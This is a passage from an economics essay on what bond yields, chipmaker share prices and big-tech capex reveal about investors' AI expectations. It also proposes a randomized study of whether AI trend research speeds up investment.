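Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is how strongly people prefer to consume now, and σ is how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%.

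Chow and his co-authors tested the connection between expected growth and real interest rates using surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by an average of 0.53 points, with estimates from 0.2 to 1. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. A widespread belief in explosive growth should therefore be easy to see in interest rates, but the effect of a forecast that made investors slightly more optimistic would be too small to distinguish from other influences.

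Rates might also stay low even if investors did expect transformative AI. More uncertainty about the future makes people save more, which pushes rates down. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The 2023 paper accepts a version of this objection, noting that if growth brings new goods that people badly want, money remains valuable to them later, so they keep saving. An investor who is certain that AI will soon make everyone rich or kill everyone also gains little by betting on it, because the winnings would arrive when she no longer needs them.

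A rise in interest rates wouldn't show what had changed investors' minds, and it might reduce AI investment. A forecast that convinced everyone would raise the cost of borrowing to build a data center, so construction would speed up only if expected profits rose by more than the extra interest.

AI companies' share prices are an even less reliable measure of timelines, as Chow and colleagues explain. Shares are worthless if AI kills everyone. If AI goes well, a government might take the profits, or the winning developer might not be publicly traded. Higher interest rates also make distant profits worth less today.

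### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US government bond yields changed around the releases of new AI models. A bond's yield is the annual return from holding it until it matures, and it falls when the bond's price rises. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

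The releases often came so close together that a single day could fall within the periods around several of them. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that treats each day's change in yield as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. To see how easily chance could produce the result, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the actual releases, and repeated the calculation for each set.

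The analysis covered periods of 15 and 30 trading days on either side of a release. For the shorter period, random dates produced a result at least as extreme about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. For the longer period, the figure was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standards. A second test, which shifted the yield data backward and forward against the release calendar, gave 8% for the shorter period and 15% for the longer one. The evidence is therefore fairly good for the shorter period but weaker for the longer one.

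The pattern was clearer when Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts. Forecasters' median date for general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that suggested faster AI progress. Random dates produced such a result 0.7% of the time for the shorter period and 4% for the longer one. The other 13 releases had no significant effect.

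Faster AI progress seems to have lowered rates, although the simple formula predicts that it should raise them. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. One would not expect good news about AI progress to have either effect.

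They discuss other explanations. Gains from AI may go mostly to wealthy households, which save a lot and buy safe bonds. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Howard Kung and James Paron, who contributed to *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, are among those who reject the pessimistic reading. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds a puzzle. According to Andrews and Farboodi, he finds that yields fall when companies release models whose weights they keep private, but rise when they release models whose weights anyone can download.

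Bond investors seem to react to AI news, but nobody knows which of their beliefs it changes. There is little sign that the releases changed expectations for AI hardware. Nvidia's shares showed no clear response to either group of releases, though traders may have anticipated the news.

### The DeepSeek shock

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, 2025, in response to news about how much compute developers needed. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, caused the drop. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's base model cost only about $5.6 million in chip rental, and many investors concluded that developers might buy fewer chips.

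However, DeepSeek had published that cost in December, a month before the fall, and had released R1 a week before it. Investors sold when the app became popular in the United States and was widely discussed, so attention seems to have mattered more than the data. A study of only the days around the December publication would have found little, and a similar study could miss the effect of a scaling paper or forecast that takes months to become famous.

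The DeepSeek shock is still the best evidence that beliefs about compute can quickly change a chipmaker's value. But DeepSeek was a developer with a product, and it did not publish its training cost for safety reasons. Investors also feared that a cheap Chinese competitor could reduce the profits of Nvidia's American customers, so beliefs about compute were not the only cause of the shock.

The fall in Nvidia's value wasn't followed by a fall in spending. Fitzgerald's figures imply that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $250 billion on capex in 2024. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, the year of the DeepSeek shock. They might have spent even more without it, but a researcher who treated Nvidia's share price as a forecast of chip purchases would have got the direction wrong.

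### Why safety research is hard to isolate

An event study of safety-motivated research would need findings that came out suddenly, on days with little other news. AI 2027 is a bad candidate because it appeared on April 3, 2025, the day after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, when share prices were falling around the world. It also came seven trading days after Google released Gemini 2.5 and seven before OpenAI released GPT-4.1. Even a large effect on Nvidia's shares would be impossible to separate from the effects of these events.

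ChatGPT makes it harder to isolate the effect of scaling research on investment. Its release in late 2022 showed that millions of people wanted to use a language model, which would have attracted investment with or without scaling-law or forecasting research. But OpenAI's scaling research helped lead to GPT-3, and ChatGPT was built on GPT-3's successors. A researcher who statistically controls for ChatGPT's effects therefore also removes one of the main ways scaling research might have affected spending. This is appropriate for estimating the effect of publishing the papers, but not the effect of doing the research at all.

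Revenue is probably the strongest rival explanation for recent spending. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Amazon's rose 39%. Google said demand for its data centers exceeded supply. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also found strong demand alongside the heavy spending.

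However, current sales can't fully justify buildings that should last for decades. About 35% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went to data centers, which have useful lives of 7 to 40 years. The other 65% went to servers and networking equipment, which last about six years. Trend research might have influenced the demand forecasts used to plan those data centers.

Access to capital better explains how companies can pay for AI investment than why they want to make it. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. If model releases made this borrowing 0.1 percentage points cheaper, the companies would save about $218 million a year in interest, a tiny amount compared with what they spend. The four largest spenders also have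 less of their own money to use. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left over after capex, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier.

Competition gives companies a reason to spend even if they doubt the most ambitious forecasts. Google's search revenue is growing more slowly because some users prefer answers from its own Gemini models, and those users could also switch to a rival's chatbot. Google therefore has to invest in AI partly to keep its existing customers.

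Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together lost about $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, largely because shareholders were worried about AI, according to Business Standard. Executives still expected to spend more in 2027. A study of share prices alone would therefore miss whatever persuaded the people who set the budgets.

### What one month would be worth

Suppose trend research had no effect except to make the AI boom happen slightly sooner. The four companies spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025 and, after their first-quarter results, planned about $725 billion for 2026. That is growth by a factor of 725/410 = 1.77 in a year, or

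1.77^(1/12) ≈ 1.049

a month. If the research brought the whole schedule forward by one month, spending in 2026 would otherwise have been 725/1.049, or about $691 billion. The research would have raised it by about 5%, or $34 billion. Other shifts work the same way:

| Spending brought forward by | 2026 capex without the research | Increase due to the research |
|---|---|---|
| One week | $717 billion | $8 billion |
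| One month | $691 billion | $34 billion |
| Three months | $629 billion | $96 billion |
| Six months | $545 billion | $180 billion |

These shifts are hypothetical, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. But $34 billion is almost four times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so even a one-month shift would matter to anyone worried about acceleration.

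A 5% change in investment caused by the research would be very hard to detect, because the companies revise their plans by more than that for many reasons. Between January and October 2026, Amazon raised its planned capex for the year by 10%, and Google and Meta raised the midpoints of their ranges by 11% and 12%. Published totals for the same year also differ. Fitzgerald put the companies' October plans at $720 billion to $740 billion, while Business Standard put them close to $750 billion.

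A rough calculation shows how many companies a study would need. Suppose half of them see a finding and half don't, the finding raises spending by 5%, and spending varies between companies by 10% (one standard deviation) for other reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10/5)² ≈ 63 companies.

There are only four companies in this example, and they watch each other closely.

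### A feasible study

Smaller investors are numerous enough for an experiment. After a group such as Epoch AI published a new finding, researchers could list about 500 investment funds, utilities and data center operators, and offer a free briefing on the finding to a randomly chosen half. Everyone could read the finding, so no investor would get secret information, but those who attended the briefing would probably pay more attention to it. A year later, the researchers would compare how much money each half had committed to AI.

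If half of those invited attended, the average effect of an invitation would be half the effect of a briefing. The study would then need four times as many participants, about 250 in each group. The other group should get an invitation too, perhaps to a briefing on AI companies' revenue, because otherwise the experiment might only measure the effect of talking to investors about AI.

The researchers would need each participant's approved budget from before the invitation and a year later, and the date and amount of every AI commitment. They would have to ask participants in advance whether they had already read the finding. They would also need to know whether the money went to an AI company or to its previous shareholders. The experiment might itself speed up investment slightly, so it should use a finding that its authors would have published and promoted anyway.

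The result would show how closer attention to a finding affects smaller investors. It wouldn't apply directly to Amazon or Google, where researchers would have to read the documents. METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic show that a developer will sometimes let outsiders see confidential material. But METR and Epoch AI shouldn't run this study, because they would be judging the influence of their own work.

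The outside researchers would read every draft of a company's AI budget from 2022 onward, together with board papers, consultants' forecasts and records of briefings. They should decide in advance what counts as influence. Under a strict rule, a finding would count only if a document written before the decision used it to set an amount or a date, and an earlier draft had a different number. Two people should apply the rule separately. The researchers should also include rejected projects, since a study of approved projects alone would miss cases where research persuaded a company to spend less.

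Supply contracts are also essential, because companies commit money long before it appears as capex. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, about 18 times its capex for the quarter. Researchers should therefore compare the date of a finding with the date the company signed the contract.
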